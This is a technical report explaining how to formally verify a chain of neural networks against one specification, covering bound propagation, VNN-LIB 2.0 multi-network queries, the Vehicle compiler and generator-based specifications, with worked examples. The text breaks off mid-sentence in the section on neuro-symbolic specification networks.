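# Verifying a chain of neural networks against a single specification

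## What does it mean to verify a chain of neural networks?

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained neural network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set. Most research concerns one network at a time, but many working systems run several in sequence. For example, one network might estimate position from a camera image, and another might turn that estimate into a steering command. In this report, a chain is two or more neural networks run in sequence, where each after the first takes the previous one's output as its input. Verifying a chain means proving a property of the last network's output for every allowed input to the first.

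### Networks and specifications

For a verifier, a neural network is just a function, a fixed rule that turns one list of numbers (a vector) into another. Training chooses the constants inside the rule, and after training they stay put. The rule works in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants, and then usually applies some simple nonlinear function to each number separately. In the verification literature that function is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

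ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

A ReLU leaves its input z unchanged when z is positive and outputs zero when z is negative. These two phases are called active and inactive, and the ReLU is linear within each. The kink between them causes most of the difficulty, because a network with k ReLUs can have up to 2^k combinations of phases, with a different linear function in each.

A specification has two halves: a condition A on the input, and a condition G that the output must then meet. A network f meets the specification if

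for every x that meets A, f(x) meets G.

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) gives the same definition with a precondition P and a postcondition Q, and illustrates it with ACAS Xu, the oldest benchmark in the field. The ACAS Xu network takes five measurements of an aircraft and an intruder (distance, angles, speeds) and chooses one of five advisories. Under one of its specifications, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" whenever the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here A is a range for each of the five measurements, and G is a constraint on the output scores. A verifier reads both from a file written in a query language, which the next section covers.

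The word "every" means that the specification applies to all inputs that meet A, including rare or strange ones. The specification does not constrain inputs that fail to meet A, so a correct proof can be of very little use if A is chosen carelessly.

### The search for a counterexample

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network meets a specification, or to find an input that breaks it. It searches for a counterexample, which is an x that meets A but for which f(x) breaks G. If it finds one, the specification is false, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that x. If none exists, f(x) meets G for every x that meets A, so the specification is true. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) expresses this as a list of constraints: x is allowed, each layer's output is correctly computed from its input, and the network's output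 is unsafe. The network is safe exactly when the list is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values meet all the constraints at once.

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP, which has compared verifiers every year since 2020, uses the same convention. As Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain, its specification files describe counterexamples, and a tool proves the property by showing that the description is unsatisfiable. (This can confuse a newcomer, since "unsat" is the good answer.)

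Testing many inputs without finding a bad one doesn't prove that none exists. A program could try a million values between −1 and 1 and still miss a bad one that lies between two of them. A proof must cover every value in that range, so the verifier has to reason about whole sets of inputs at once.

The basic method is bound propagation. The verifier starts from the ranges that A allows and works out, layer by layer, a range that contains every value each number can take. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule for the simplest version. If a layer's inputs lie in ranges with centres μ and half-widths r, then multiplying by the weights W and adding the constants b gives ranges with centres Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU never decreases, so the verifier only has to apply it to the two ends of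 each range. The result is a box, which gives a lower and an upper limit for each number but doesn't record how the numbers are related. A box is one kind of over-approximation, a set that contains every value the network can produce and perhaps others. If every value in the over-approximation meets G, then the network meets G too.

Those "others" can spoil a proof. Take the small network

h(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x)

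with the specification that x between −1 and 1 gives an output of at most 1.5. The first ReLU ranges from 0 to 2 and the second from 0 to 1, so the propagated upper limit on the difference is 2 − 0 = 2, which is too high. The true maximum is 1. To reach 2 the network would need x = 1 in the first ReLU and x ≤ 0 in the second, and there is only one x. This is the weakness that *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes: interval arithmetic ignores dependencies between the numbers, and the slack grows as it passes through further layers.

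Better verifiers carry more information forward by keeping two linear functions of the network's input for each unit instead of two numbers. One function stays below the unit's value and the other stays above it. A ReLU whose phase cannot change over the allowed inputs needs no approximation. If the phase can change, the ReLU's input z ranges from a negative l to a positive u. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) shows that the upper function is then the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one is αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. In h, the first ReLU is always active and equals x + 1, while the second is at least αx, so h(x) ≤ x + 1 − αx. With α = 0 the upper limit is 2 again, but with α = 1 the x cancels and the limit is exactly 1, which proves the specification. The choice of slope can therefore decide whether the proof succeeds, and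 α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, tunes its slopes by gradient ascent.

When the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller ones, computes bounds for each, and splits again wherever they fall short. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes two ways to split: dividing the set of allowed inputs, and fixing the phase of a ReLU that could be either active or inactive. Suppose a verifier for h can use only boxes. Cutting the inputs at 0 gives an upper limit of 1 on the left half, which is low enough, but the limit on the right half is still 2, which is too high. Cutting the right half at 0.5 gives a limit of 1.5 on both of its pieces. All three pieces now pass, and together they cover every allowed input, so the specification holds. A real counterexample in any piece would have refuted it.

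Splitting can make the tree of subproblems grow exponentially, according to *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026), so a good deal of effort goes into choosing what to split and discarding branches early. These techniques are unlikely to remove the problem altogether, because verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, and every known method therefore takes exponential time in the worst case.

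### Sound and complete

A verifier can answer "proved", "broken" or "unknown". It is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it always answers "proved" or "broken". Bound propagation alone is sound but incomplete, because bounds that are too loose neither prove nor disprove the specification. The 2026 competition included a deliberately minimal tool of this kind, SuperSimple. It first looks for a counterexample, then computes bounds by two methods in turn, the second of which adjusts the slopes to tighten the bounds. It never splits the problem, and it answers "unknown" if the bounds are still too loose. Adding branch and bound can make a verifier complete for ReLU networks, because there are only finitely many combinations of phases to check. In practice, a complete verifier often runs out of time.

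The use of "complete" varies somewhat. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier complete if it returns "true" whenever the specification is true. By that definition, a program that tries some inputs, finds nothing wrong and answers "true" is complete, even though it is unsound. SobolBox, another entrant in 2026, works similarly. It estimates the range of a network's outputs from sampled inputs, and its own description calls its "unsat" answers high-confidence but unsound.

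Soundness is the property a user cannot do without, because an incomplete verifier wastes time, whereas an unsound one may certify a dangerous network. The competition's scoring reflects this. A correct answer earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. If two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample that the organisers can confirm by running the network on it.

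### From one network to a chain

Let f be a network that turns n numbers into k numbers, and let g be one that turns k numbers into m. Running f and then g gives the chain g∘f, whose output on x is g(f(x)). We call the vector f(x), which f passes to g, the interface.

Mathematically, a chain of networks is still a function, and a single network is already a composition of layers, so one could regard g∘f as a deeper network. Conversely, *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) splits large single networks into chains because the pieces need less memory to verify. The difference between a chain and a single network is practical. People often train f and g separately, keep them in separate files and think of them as having separate purposes, which makes it tempting to verify them separately too.

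But a specification for the chain is a different thing from a specification for each network. The single specification is

for every x that meets A, g(f(x)) meets G,

and the interface does not appear in it. Separate specifications do mention the interface, and twice: f must turn every input that meets A into a vector that meets some condition B, and g must turn every vector that meets some condition C into an output that meets G. These two add up to the single specification if every vector that meets B also meets C. Otherwise they may not. Suppose somebody proves that a perception network's estimate of position is never off by more than a metre, and somebody else proves that a controller steers safely when its estimate is off by at most half a metre. Both proofs are correct, and it does not follow that the two networks are safe together.

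A chain can also meet the single specification even though one of its networks breaks its own. For example, a perception network might make errors of two metres on a few images, violating its own specification, while the controller still responds safely on those images. Verifying the chain means checking the final output, so an error at the interface matters only if it makes that output violate the single specification.

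One kind of chain is an encoder followed by a decoder. The encoder compresses an image or a signal into a short vector, and the decoder rebuilds the original from it. This vector is the interface between the two networks. Its entries usually have no meaning a person could describe, so it is hard to specify what the encoder alone should do. It is easier to specify the pair. One can require that, for every image within a small distance of a given one, the rebuilt image lies within a slightly larger distance of the given one. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) mentions encoder-decoder architectures as a case where one wants to constrain how several networks interact.

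When a perception network feeds a controller, the interface between them has a meaning. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) studies an aircraft that taxis along a runway. A network takes an 8 by 16 pixel greyscale image, derived from a camera on the wing, and estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The pair (p, θ) is the interface to a fixed rule, which sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ. A single layer with no ReLU can compute that rule, so it counts as a very small second network.

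The same work also puts a generator in front of the camera network. A generator is a network that produces inputs, usually images, from a few numbers that describe the scene. Here the numbers are the aircraft's true position and heading, and two latent variables, which stand for variation that the position and heading leave out, such as how visible the dashes of the centre line are. The interface between the generator and the image-based controller is a 128-pixel image, but the chain as a whole starts from four numbers, so the condition A can be a range for each of them.

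### A chain small enough to check by hand

One tiny chain will serve as an example in the sections that follow. The first network takes a single number and returns two:

f(x) = (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x))

The second takes two numbers and returns one:

g(a, b) = ReLU(a + b)

The interface is the pair (a, b). For x = 0.6 the first network returns (0.6, 0) and the second returns 0.6. For x = −0.6 the pair is (0, 0.6), and the output is again 0.6. The chain computes the absolute value |x|.

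The specification is that for every x between −1 and 1, the output g(f(x)) is at most 1. We can prove this by splitting on the sign of x, as a verifier might split on the phase of a ReLU.

If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(−x) = 0. The interface is (x, 0), the sum is x, and the output is ReLU(x) = x, which is at most 1.

If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(−x) = −x. The interface is (0, −x), and the sum is −x. Since −x is not negative, the output is also −x, which is again at most 1.

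The two cases cover every allowed x, so there is no counterexample and the specification holds.

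## How is a property of the whole chain written down?

To prove the |x| example with a verifier instead of by hand, someone has to write the specification in a file that the program can read. Until December 2025, the standard format for these files could describe only one network.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and merged files

The format is VNN-LIB. Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNNLIB and CoCoNet*, describe the principles behind its first version. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file is a list of assertions about variables with fixed names: X0, X1 and so on are the network's inputs, and Y0, Y1 and so on are its outputs. Take the small network h from earlier, whose output should be at most 1.5 when its input lies between −1 and 1. The file would be:

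```
(assert (>= X0 -1.0))
(assert (<= X0 1.0))
(assert (> Y0 1.5))
```

The last line describes a bad output, because the file describes a counterexample. The network is stored in a separate file, usually in ONNX, a common format that represents a trained network as a graph of operations. The user passes both files to the verifier.

Nothing here names the network that X0 belongs to, because the file can refer to only one network, with one input vector and one output vector. Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025) point out in *The CAISAR Platform* that no other variables may appear in the file. It therefore cannot refer to a second network, or to the interface between two. People who wanted to verify a chain had to merge the ONNX files first, connecting f's output to g's input, and then write an ordinary query about the merged network.

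People also changed the networks themselves because of the format. Ladner and colleagues reproduce the benchmark proposers' accounts of this. In the LinearizeNN benchmark, the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller has to stay close to a linear function of its input. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no convenient way to compare outputs with inputs, so the proposers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output. One application in the NN4Sys benchmark is a database index made of several networks in a tree, where the first network's prediction determines which network runs next. The proposers found this switch inconvenient or impossible to verify, so they trained one larger network to replace the tree.

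### Two objections to merging

Roy and colleagues, who wrote the paper on VNN-LIB 2.0, object to merged files on two grounds. One is that the file the verifier checks is not the set of files that people deploy. The other is that a verifier cannot share bounds between copies of the same network once a merge has hidden the fact that they are copies. Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey (2024), in *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries*, make the same two points. (Matthew Daggitt is an author of both papers, so this is less independent agreement than it looks.)

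The deployment objection applies to every chain, but how serious it is depends on how the merge was done. If a script copies each operation of f and g unchanged and connects them correctly, the merged network computes exactly g∘f, at least in ideal arithmetic. The remaining risks are a mistake in the script and a merged file that nobody rebuilt after retraining f. The objection is much more serious for the NN4Sys index, because the replacement network is a different function from the tree, so a proof about the network does not apply to the tree.

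The objection about copies matters less for chains. If f and g are different networks and each runs once, there are no copies and nothing to share. The objection does apply when the same network appears twice, for example when a controller acts at two successive time steps or a specification compares the chain's outputs on two inputs.

### Languages that do the merging for the user

One remedy is to let the user write about separate networks and have a tool join them. DNNV is a framework that translates properties into the input formats of various verifiers, and DNNP is its property language, built on Python. The documentation page DNNV's *Networks* describes an operation called compose, which makes one network's output the input of another. With the names used here, a property of a chain looks like this:

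```
f = Network("f")
g = Network("g")
N = g.compose(f)
Forall(x, N(x) > 0)
```

Running N on x is the same as running f on x and then g on the result. The property requires N's output to be positive for every x.

DNNP can also slice a network with the expression N[start:end], which selects part of the graph, counting from the inputs, or from the outputs if the numbers are negative. For example, you can state a property of the third layer's output in a six-layer network while still giving DNNV the full file. Slicing is the reverse of composition, so if you have only the merged file for a chain, you can cut out f and state a property of the interface.

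The stated aim of both operations is to let people write specifications over production models without customising a model for each specification. This answers much of the deployment objection, because users keep the original files and never have to maintain a merged one. But N is still a single network, so anyone relying on the proof has to trust DNNV's joining code instead of their own.

CAISAR, a verification platform from the French research institute CEA List, takes a similar route with a richer language. Its specifications use WhyML, a language that programmers already use to prove properties of ordinary software. Alberti and colleagues give an example called "sequencing", whose central lines are:

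```
let out_1 = nn_1 @@ perturbed_e in
let out_2 = nn_2 @@ out_1 in
```

The symbol @@ applies a network to a vector. The full example takes every entry in a dataset, allows each number in the entry to change by up to 0.01, and runs the two networks in sequence. It then requires the second network to score class 1 at least as high as every other class. CAISAR translates specifications like this by building parts of them into a new network graph, until the rest is a query that an existing verifier can read. It can target nine verification tools this way without modifying them.

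A CAISAR pipeline can include models other than neural networks. Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) mention one in *CAISAR* where a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, processes a network's output. The 2025 version of CAISAR translates such a classifier into the same kind of graph it uses for networks.

Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey judge both tools more harshly, listing DNNV and CAISAR as languages in which a specification can contain only one application of one network. This seems wrong for CAISAR, given the sequencing example, and Cordeiro and colleagues, with Daggitt among them, credit CAISAR with handling specifications that involve several networks. It would be more accurate to say that these tools had to reduce such specifications to one network because the underlying query format supported only one.

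### VNN-LIB 2.0

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced a new version of the VNN-LIB format on 14 December 2025, and the paper by Roy and colleagues followed in May 2026. Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so every team wrote its own parser and the tools accepted slightly different files. Version 2.0 has a grammar, a type system and a precise mathematical meaning. Its authors have also written out all three in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs.

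A query now has three parts: the version number, one or more network declarations, and the assertions. Each declaration gives the network a name and lists its inputs and outputs, with a numeric type and a shape for each. After the version line, the |x| example can look like this:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output P real [2]))

(declare-network g
  (declare-input Q real [2])
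  (declare-output Z real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (== Q[0] P[0]))
(assert (== Q[1] P[1]))
(assert (> Z[0] 1.0))
```

The first two assertions constrain the chain's input, and the last describes a bad output. The middle two connect the networks by requiring g's inputs to equal f's outputs.

The query needs the two equalities because the declarations alone let Q take any value, whatever X is. Roy and colleagues define a query as the question of whether, given the network files, some assignment to all the declared inputs satisfies every assertion. Here the declared inputs are X and Q, so one picks any number for X and any pair of numbers for Q, runs f on X to get P and g on Q to get Z, and checks the five assertions. Without the two equalities, X = 0 and Q = (1, 1) would satisfy the rest, because g(1, 1) = 2. The verifier would then report a counterexample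 that the real chain can never produce, since f(0) is (0, 0) and the chain's output there is 0. With the equalities, Q has to be f(X), Z has to be g(f(X)), and the query is unsatisfiable, as the hand proof showed.

Because Q is an input, a reported counterexample has to include values for both X and Q. A reader can check the counterexample by ignoring the value of Q, running f on X, and running g on the result.

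Roy and colleagues' multi-network examples put networks side by side and never feed one into another. However, the grammar allows a query to link networks in sequence, because an assertion may compare any two arithmetic expressions, == is one of the permitted comparisons, and a variable may come from any declared network. No rule prevents an assertion from equating one network's outputs with the next network's inputs.

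A declaration can also state how its network relates to one already declared. If the second declaration contains (equal-to f), both names must refer to the same model file. If it contains (isomorphic-to f), the networks must have the same graph structure but may have different weights, as happens after retraining. Either statement lets a verifier reuse results about one network for the other, which answers the objection about copies. A specification for a chain that runs a controller three times would declare the controller once, then add two more declarations, both equal to the first. The third cannot refer to the second because the standard forbids references to a declaration that itself refers to another.

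Somebody who already has a merged file can use declare-hidden, which gives a name to a value computed inside a network. For the merged |x| chain, one could write:

```
(declare-hidden P real [2] "interface")
```

The string in quotation marks is the name of that value in the ONNX file. Assertions can then constrain P directly. Relying on this name is less robust than declaring two networks, because the names of internal values can change when somebody exports the model again. The verifier matches declared inputs and outputs to the file by their order, so a change of name doesn't affect them.

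An assertion has to refer to individual numbers, so the link needs one equality for each number in the interface. That's fine for a pair of numbers, but the 128-pixel image that links the generator to the camera network in the taxiing example would need 128 equalities. A verifier is also supposed to stop with an error if the files passed to it use different versions of the ONNX operator set. This could easily affect chains whose networks come from different teams, although Roy and colleagues say that discussions on loosening the rule are under way.

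### Both sides of an interface need the same type

In the query above, every number has the type "real". A declaration can also use the types that networks run with, such as float32 or float16, which store a number in 32 or 16 bits. Roy and colleagues require both sides of a comparison to have the same type. They note that some conversions would be harmless, since every float16 value is also a float32 value, but the standard doesn't currently permit them. So if f produces float32 numbers and g accepts float16 numbers, the equality Q[0] = P[0] is an error.

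This restriction prevents a subtle mistake. Suppose the standard allowed the comparison by converting the float16 value to float32 first. The equality would then hold only when float16 could represent f's output exactly, which it could not for most inputs. On those inputs, the running system would round f's output and continue, but the query would exclude them from the search. A verifier could then correctly answer "unsatisfiable" even though the deployed chain breaks the specification on one of the excluded inputs.

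A user whose networks have mismatched types can either put the rounding step into one of the ONNX files, so that the types agree, or declare every variable as "real". A query must use "real" for all of its variables or for none, and using it explicitly allows the verifier to treat the networks as functions on exact real numbers. The query then leaves out all rounding, both at the interface and inside the networks, so the answer may be wrong for the system that runs.

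### How Vehicle compiles g(f(x))

Few people would want to write these queries by hand for a large network. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, present a language in which the user writes a specification once, in meaningful units, and a compiler translates it for other tools. One of their examples is a car whose sensor reports its distance from the middle of the road, between −4 and 4 metres. The controller network expects that reading rescaled to between 0 and 1. The user writes that the reading is at most 3.25 metres either way, and the compiler turns this into a range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. (For the upper end, (3.25 + 4)/8 = 0.90625.)

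Vehicle originally produced queries for one verifier, Marabou. The slides *Formal Verification of Neural-Cyber-Physical systems* (Daggitt, June 2026) show Vehicle producing VNN-LIB 2.0 queries.

The 2024 paper by Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey gives the compilation algorithm, which accepts applications of networks nested to any depth. The main difficulty is that the compiler must remove all of the specification's own variables, called user variables. A VNN-LIB query can contain only network variables, which are the inputs and outputs of declared networks.

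For the |x| chain, the user would specify that g(f(x)) ≤ 1 for every x between −1 and 1. A query can only test whether something exists, so the compiler negates the specification. It produces a query that tests whether any x satisfies both −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and g(f(x)) > 1, and records that a "no" means the specification holds.

It then works on g(f(x)) from the outside in. For the application of g, it creates two fresh network variables, Q for the input and Z for the output. It replaces g(f(x)) by Z, so that the condition becomes Z > 1, and notes the equality Q = f(x) for later. When it comes to compile that equality, it finds an application of f. It creates X and P in the same way, replaces f(x) by P, and notes that X = x. This last equality contains no network, so there is nothing left to unfold. The compiler now has:

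−1 ≤ x, x ≤ 1, Z > 1, Q = P, X = x.

In his slides, Daggitt describes this as changing the model of the network "from a function to a relation". The query now contains two variables, X and P, related by f, instead of the expression f(x). The step is safe because each noted equality constrains only an input variable that the compiler has just created, so it cannot change the meaning of anything that was already there.

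The only user variable left is x. The compiler looks for an equality that it can solve for x, finds X = x, and substitutes X for x everywhere. This leaves −1 ≤ X, X ≤ 1, Z > 1 and Q = P. Splitting Q = P into its two entries gives the query written by hand above.

The order of these steps matters a lot for images. The compiler first tries to eliminate a whole vector or image with one equality, and works with individual numbers only if that fails. When it always worked with individual numbers, compilation became impractical for robustness specifications over even fairly small networks. With the optimisation, compilation time grew linearly as the input went from 100 to 6,000 numbers, and all ten ACAS Xu properties compiled into 42 queries in about 0.47 seconds. The algorithm should also work for chains, but none of the three specifications timed in the paper was a chain, so its speed on them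 was not measured there.

The last step removes duplicates. Suppose the user wants the output to lie between 0 and 1, and writes g(f(x)) ≥ 0 and g(f(x)) ≤ 1. The compiler creates fresh variables for every application, so it has two copies of f and two of g. Each extra copy can increase the verifier's running time exponentially. The compiler therefore looks for applications of the same network whose inputs must be equal, and merges them. It does this after eliminating the user variables, because two inputs can be equal without looking the same in the specification. For example, f(u) and f(v) are duplicates if u = v appears on another line.

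The two copies of f have equal inputs, so they are easy to merge. The two copies of g take P and P′, the outputs of the two copies of f, as inputs, and the list doesn't establish that P = P′ until the copies of f have been merged. The published pseudocode goes through the networks once, one at a time, so it would miss the duplicate of g unless it processed f first. The query would still be correct, but solving it would take longer.

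### Two things Vehicle cannot express

The algorithm imposes two restrictions, which Daggitt, Kokke and Atkey attribute to current verifiers. The first is that a specification cannot mix "for every" and "there exists" by nesting one inside the other. Here is a true statement about the |x| chain that this excludes:

for every t between 0 and 1, there is an x between −1 and 1 with g(f(x)) = t.

The property "for every t in the range, there is an x such that g(f(x)) = t" means that the chain can produce every output in the range. Its negation is "there is a t in the range such that, for every x, g(f(x)) ≠ t". A verifier could search for t, but to confirm that a particular t works it would have to check every x, and a single query cannot express that check. The compiler stops with an error when it reaches the inner "for every".

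Properties of the excluded form can matter in practice. In the taxiing example, one might want to know that, for every position and heading, at least one setting of the latent variables gives an image from which the camera network estimates the position to within a metre. If this were false, the network would fail at some position and heading under all conditions the generator can draw. The usual safety specification requires a good estimate for every position and every setting of the latent variables. It uses only "for every", so it is not excluded.

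A user can sometimes avoid the restriction by giving a rule for finding the value that should exist. In the |x| example, x = t always works, so the user can instead check whether g(f(t)) = t for every t between 0 and 1. For the runway, the rule would have to pick suitable latent variables for each position, and there may be no simple rule that does this.

The other restriction is that the compiler must be able to recover the user's variables from the network's inputs. If a network receives a + b and a − b as its inputs X0 and X1, then a = (X0 + X1)/2 and b = (X0 − X1)/2, so the compiler can eliminate both a and b. If the network receives only a², a compiler that solves only linear equations will fail. The transformations that a user can apply to a variable before giving it to a network therefore depend on the compiler's equation solver. Rescaling metres to a number between 0 and 1 is linear,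 so a linear solver can handle it.

For a chain, this mostly restricts what happens before the first network. Suppose the first network outputs a distance in metres and the second takes centimetres, so the specification contains g(100·f(x)). The compiler records Q = 100·P, where P is the first network's output and Q is the second's input. Both are network variables, which may stay in the query, so the compiler doesn't have to solve for either. A nonlinear rule between the networks would also compile, although few verifiers accept nonlinear constraints.

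### Which verifiers accept several networks?

A verifier can support VNN-LIB 2.0 without supporting all of this. The standard's common command-line interface lets a tool declare its capabilities, for example that it takes only single-network queries. Roy and colleagues included this so that developers could adopt the new format without implementing everything at once.

The 2026 competition was the first to use the new format. According to Ladner and colleagues, most tools could read most of the VNN-LIB 2.0 files and fell back on the 1.0 version when they met something unfamiliar. Of the tools, PyRAT, which came third, is most clearly described as supporting several networks. Its developers, also at CEA List, extended it to queries with multiple networks and inputs. They credit its use of zonotopes, over-approximations that, unlike boxes, can record how numbers depend on one another. SobolBox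 reads only VNN-LIB 1.0. Agate, an early prototype, reads the new format but merges the network and the query into a single model before solving, so the merging now happens inside the verifier.

Two benchmarks that came only in VNN-LIB 2.0, isomorphic ACAS Xu and monotonic ACAS Xu, seem from their names to have involved several networks or several copies of one, but the competition report doesn't describe them. Each had 50 instances. On the isomorphic set, α,β-CROWN solved all 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. On the monotonic set, where every instance had a counterexample, those four tools and NNV each solved at least 47. So perhaps five tools can handle queries of this kind, though the report doesn't specify whether they work on the networks separately or merge them first.

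Neither benchmark seems to have been a chain. The competition included chains, such as a generator followed by a network that estimates distance from the generated image, but it supplied each one as a single merged network. Every benchmark in its main track also came in a VNN-LIB 1.0 version, which can describe only one network. No query in the 2026 competition appears to have used equalities to link one network's outputs to another's inputs.

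A verifier that succeeds on the two ACAS Xu benchmarks may not do as well on such queries. A query that compares two networks usually states a range for each network's input, so bound propagation can start from both. In the |x| query, only X has a stated range. Before a verifier can compute any bounds for g, it has to propagate the range of X through f and use the equalities to carry the result to Q. A tool that passes only a box from P to Q will also lose the fact that P[0] and P[1] are never both positive.

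## Why add a network to the chain only to state the property?

Every condition in a VNN-LIB query is an arithmetic constraint on individual numbers. Such constraints can describe an aircraft's distance or a sensor reading, but nobody knows a formula over pixels for "this is a photograph of a road" or "there is a stop sign in this image". A trained network can approximate such a condition, and verifiers can analyze networks. So researchers sometimes add a network that will never run in the deployed system, only so that the specification can refer to its output.

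### A generator that restricts the inputs

A classifier for 784-pixel pictures of clothes accepts any 784 numbers between 0 and 1, and almost all such inputs look like static. Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, argue that the network's behaviour on these inputs should count as undefined, because nobody trained it to do anything specific with them. A counterexample made of static is then a false alarm, but it still prevents a proof, since one counterexample makes the specification false even if the network behaves well on every real picture.

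Their remedy is to put a generator M in front of the network N and verify the chain N∘M. Somebody first trains a generative model on the kind of image that N will receive. One option is a variational autoencoder, an encoder-decoder pair whose interface is a few latent variables. The decoder alone becomes M. Another is a generative adversarial network, in which M learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. (There is no scene description here, so all of M's inputs are latent variables.) The original specification, that N(x) meets G for every x that meets A, becomes

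for every z in a box, if M(z) meets A, then N(M(z)) meets G.

If the verifier finds a z that violates this, running M on z gives an image that violates the original specification. DNNV's documentation lists this method as one use of its compose operation.

Training pushes the latent variables towards a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so Toledo and colleagues use a box in which each variable ranges from −c to c. They state that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but that figure is for a single latent variable, and the share falls as variables are added. With c = 3, the box contains 99.7% of the distribution for one variable, 99.5% for two, and only about 25% for 512.

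Their first experiment used a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a set of pictures of clothes, and 20 specifications. The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives exact formulas. In one of them, whenever "sneaker" (class 7) has the highest score, that score must be closer to the score for "sandal" (class 5) than to the score for "shirt" (class 6):

|N(x)₇ − N(x)₆| > |N(x)₇ − N(x)₅|.

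The generator had only two latent variables and one hidden layer of 24 neurons, so that every verifier could handle it. The team ran three verifiers and four falsifiers, which are programs that look for counterexamples but cannot prove that a specification holds. Each tool ran five times on each specification, with and without the generator.

Toledo and colleagues judged how realistic the counterexamples were by training a larger autoencoder and measuring how closely it could reproduce each one. On a similarity scale where identical images score 1, the median was under 0.1 without the generator and over 0.6 with it. Most tools found fewer counterexamples with the generator, and the most successful falsifier's count fell from 85 to 71. No verifier proved anything without the generator, but nnenum proved 25 problems with it, which probably means 25 of its 100 runs, since there were only 20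 specifications. The comparison is imperfect because nnenum also failed with floating-point errors on many specifications without the generator.

The similarity score is not fully independent of the generator, because both the generator and the scoring network were autoencoders trained on the same kind of pictures. The generated counterexamples tended to score higher than real test images, perhaps because the score partly favours smooth, blurry images that any autoencoder can easily reproduce. Still, the pictures themselves support the main finding. The falsifiers' counterexamples look like random noise without the generator, while many of those found with it are recognisably boots, trousers or sandals.

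The 25 proofs are harder to use because they cover only images that the generator M can produce. M has only two latent variables, so its images form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space, and a real photograph of a sneaker almost certainly lies off that surface. The proofs matter in practice only to the extent that M covers real images.

The second experiment used DroNet, a network of over 475,000 neurons that predicts a drone's steering angle and its probability of collision from a 200 by 200 image. Its ten specifications limit how sharply the drone may turn when the predicted probability is in a given range. The verifiers did not scale to this size, so the team used one falsifier. Without a generator, it found violations in all 50 runs. It found 28 violations across six specifications with an autoencoder in front of DroNet, and nine across two specifications with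 an adversarially trained generator. The choice of generator therefore greatly affected which specifications seemed to fail.

Verifiers can now handle some larger generators. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results on two benchmarks of this kind. In one, cGAN, the generator takes a distance and four noise values and draws a vehicle at that distance ahead of the camera. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the estimate must stay within a range slightly wider than the range of requested distances. Three verifiers, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and NeuralSAT, solved all 21 instances, proving the property in nine and finding counterexamples in 12. A counterexample does not show which network is at fault, since the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance or the second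 network may have estimated the distance wrongly.

The other benchmark, dist-shift, is based on work by Haoze Wu and colleagues on real-world distribution shifts. Its generator takes an image of a handwritten digit and latent variables that describe a distortion, and outputs a slanted version of the digit. In each instance, the original digit is fixed and only the latent variables vary, within a small region. The classifier must label every resulting image correctly. The generator's task is much easier than in the FashionMNIST experiment, because it only has to model how one image can change. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA each solved all 72 instances, proving 65 and refuting seven.

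### A network that supplies a concept

Instead of restricting the inputs, an added network can supply a word that the specification needs. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. A formula for this would have to cover the position, shape, angle and colour of every possible stop sign. They propose training a second network to detect stop signs and writing the rule in terms of its answer. If f is the controller and g is the detector, the specification is

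for every image x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

They call g a specification network. Strictly speaking, f and g do not form a chain, since both take the same image and neither feeds the other. In their language, NESAL, a specification has a condition on the inputs, a list of network applications, and a condition on the results:

```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  ∧  y2 ← g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  →  y1 = decelerate }
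```

To check it, they translate both networks into logic, one neuron at a time. For a ReLU neuron, let Y be the weighted sum of its inputs and X its output. The formula for the neuron fixes Y as that sum and adds two rules: if Y ≤ 0 then X = 0, and if Y > 0 then X = Y. Joining the formulas for all of f's neurons with "and" gives a formula φ_f that is true exactly when the numbers are those that f would compute. Doing the same for g gives φ_g. A solver then looks for numbers that satisfy

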